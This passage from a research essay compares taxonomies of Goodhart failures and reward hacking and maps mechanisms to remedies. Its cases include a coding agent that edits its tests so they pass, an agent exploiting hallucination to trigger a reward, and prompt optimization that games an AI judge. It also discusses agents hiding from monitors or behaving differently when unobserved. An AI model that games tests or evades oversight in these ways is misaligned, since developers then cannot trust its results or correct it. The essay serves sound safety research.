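A failure can have one explanation and several possible repairs. In an account that Dharna and colleagues retell, an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* earned reward for seeing new screens. It soon stopped exploring and stayed in the first town, where animated flowers and water kept producing slightly different images. Dharna and colleagues explain that the trap depended on the reward for novelty, the moving scenery and the agent's view of raw pixels. The developer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent moved on. A record of that repair alone would leave out that removing the animations could also have worked, and might leave out the warning that a less detailed view could lead the agent to find another kind of novelty.

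A list of remedies can also look complete only because nobody has seen the next failure yet. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent earned the reward in an unprecedented 40 percent of games, often without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which made every monster look like a different one each turn. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which triggered the reward. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick, so a catalog of their failures would have contained no remedy for it. A researcher who asked what else could produce the Oracle's image might have anticipated it.

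The most systematic attempt to classify Goodhart failures by their causes is Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research organization Convergence Analysis. It starts from the idea that anyone who fully understood how an action affects the goal, and how the goal affects its measure, could choose the best action. On this view, every Goodhart failure is a mistake about structure, function or randomness. Structure means what causes what. Researchers long suspected, for example, that certain plaques in the brain help to cause Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom. Function means the shape of a relation, which doctors got wrong when they advised keeping small children away from allergens and the advice made allergies more likely. A mistake about randomness is a misjudgment of the odds, such as treating catastrophic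 accidents as rarer than they are.

The four Goodhart categories don't match these three one to one. Mateusz treats causal Goodhart as a mistake about structure and extremal Goodhart as a special case of a mistake about function. In regressional Goodhart, the action affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. Adversarial Goodhart belongs to a second dimension, which describes how the mistake came about. The agent may have learned something false, something true that later became outdated, or something that its own action made false. Adversarial Goodhart is an example of outdated knowledge.

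Mateusz writes that this second dimension might help in finding remedies, but doesn't list any. Possible remedies include better data to correct false beliefs, regular checks to catch knowledge that has gone out of date, and a small trial to show whether an action breaks the relation it relies on. But the coding agent example shows how hard the dimension is to apply. Passing tests was a good sign of working software until training gave the agent a reason to edit the tests. One could say that the agent changed the situation, so the company's knowledge went out of date, or that the company's own training made that knowledge false. Both descriptions are correct, and they lead to different remedies.

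### How the schemes do on the four tests

No scheme does well on all four tests. The entries below are judgments based on the cases above.

| Scheme | Can researchers assign a case? | Do the remedies differ? | Is there room for failures without a remedy? | Will it outlast today's methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way taxonomy | Often only after an argument | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, three forces | No, the forces act together | Yes | Hardly | The forces, but not all the remedies |
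| Wang and colleagues, four levels | Usually | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Dharna and colleagues | Often only after the repair | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Shihab and colleagues | Often, with detectors | Not tested | Yes | Partly |
| DeepMind's risk areas | If they can tell what the system knew | Yes, with some overlap | Yes | Yes |
| Mateusz | Only with a good causal model | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

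The schemes that make cases easy to assign rely on evidence an investigator can observe, such as a changed file. DeepMind's areas are harder to apply, because the difference between a mistake and misalignment depends on what the system knew. The areas do better on the third test, because they keep structural risks visible to readers even though DeepMind's technical plan leaves those risks out. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that structural risks often need a new solution for each case, including new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone.

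The fourth test is the hardest to apply in advance, but systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts give some idea of the result. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, extends Wang and colleagues' account to these systems. In one example, an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. So reward hacking takes a familiar form even when the model's weights stay the same.

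The remedies carry over less well. A developer can set a KL budget for training or cap the number of words that may change in a prompt. Both limit optimization in some sense, but Wahi points out that only the KL budget directly limits how much the model's behavior changes. One new line in a prompt can change behavior a lot, and a long addition may change it very little. A taxonomy that listed "limit optimization" as a remedy would still be correct for prompts, but an engineer who applied it by capping word changes might get little protection.

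Wahi also shows that the term "co-adaptation" is too broad, because it covers both a model that keeps adjusting to a fixed judge and one whose judge developers keep repairing. He warns against assuming that a defense against one process will control the other.

### Crossing mechanisms with remedies

Researchers could combine the two kinds of taxonomy in a table, with the mechanisms in the rows and the parts that a remedy can change in the columns. Each cell would hold a forecast of how well that kind of remedy works against that mechanism. The version below draws on the advice and experiments discussed so far.

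| | Change the proxy | Limit the optimization | Change the environment | Change the oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Measure more accurately, discount unreliable scores | Wasteful if the noise is even and has a light tail | No obvious use | Add an independent second measurement |
| Extremal | Collect data on unfamiliar cases | Quantilize or stop early | Close off the extreme cases | Collect fresh feedback as the model changes |
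| Causal | Remove features that don't cause quality | Little use if the gains were never real | Keep the agent from altering the proxy | Check actions as well as results |
| Adversarial | Keep part of the proxy hidden | Weak, since an opponent can influence what looks ordinary | Restrict the agent's access | Monitor, but expect penalties to encourage hiding |

The table makes it easier to decide what to do about the coding agent. The company may not know whether the agent is a causal or an adversarial case, but the environment column lists nearly the same remedy for both, so the company can put the tests out of the agent's reach immediately. The two rows differ more on oversight, so the company needs to find out which case it has only if it wants to penalize the edits its monitor finds. To find out, it could test whether the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking.

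The table also shows where dependable remedies are missing. Every entry in the adversarial row is either a barrier that a more capable agent might get around or a remedy that comes with a warning. A plain list of remedies would include hidden tests, access limits and monitoring, and might suggest that the problem is under control.

Only a few of the sixteen cells have been tested experimentally, and some of those results are mixed. Carey's quantilizers, for example, clearly beat plain imitation in only one of three environments. A cell can also be too coarse. The regressional row should be split into separate rows for light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise. A failure with several mechanisms would still need several cells, and the table wouldn't show which mechanism matters most. The table would be most useful as a list of experiments to run, with each empty or doubtful cell as a candidate.

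### Has a remedy-based scheme changed anyone's choice?

Nobody seems to have shown that organizing a taxonomy around remedies has served research better. Wang and colleagues sorted remedies that other researchers had already developed, much as Krakovna and Kumar did in 2019. Dharna and colleagues classified their cases after the repairs. Shihab and colleagues used their categories to build detectors but not to choose among remedies. Wahi used the survey's three forces to compare defenses across weights, selection and prompts, and his comparison could help a developer avoid a defense that doesn't transfer. But the comparison rests on mathematics, published results and a small numerical example, and he reports no new experiments with language models.

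DeepMind's grouping of AI risks comes closest to a taxonomy organized around remedies, because it shaped a research plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Its researchers set aside mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering to handle most of them, and structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone. Security and access limits keep dangerous abilities away from malicious users, while better oversight and training are supposed to produce a model that doesn't want to cause harm. Labeling a risk "misuse" rather than "misalignment" therefore changes what the company does about it, whereas in most papers that mention a Goodhart category, the label doesn't affect what the researchers do.

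It is less clear that the grouping led to the mitigations. DeepMind's researchers grouped risks that they thought needed similar mitigations, so they must already have had a good idea of what those mitigations were. The grouping may have organized their choices without changing them. Researchers could test whether any of these schemes improves decisions by running the same kind of experiment as for the Goodhart categories, with a different taxonomy for each team of engineers. They could also apply the repairs each team chose and measure how well the repaired models did the real task, to learn whether any difference between the choices improved performance.
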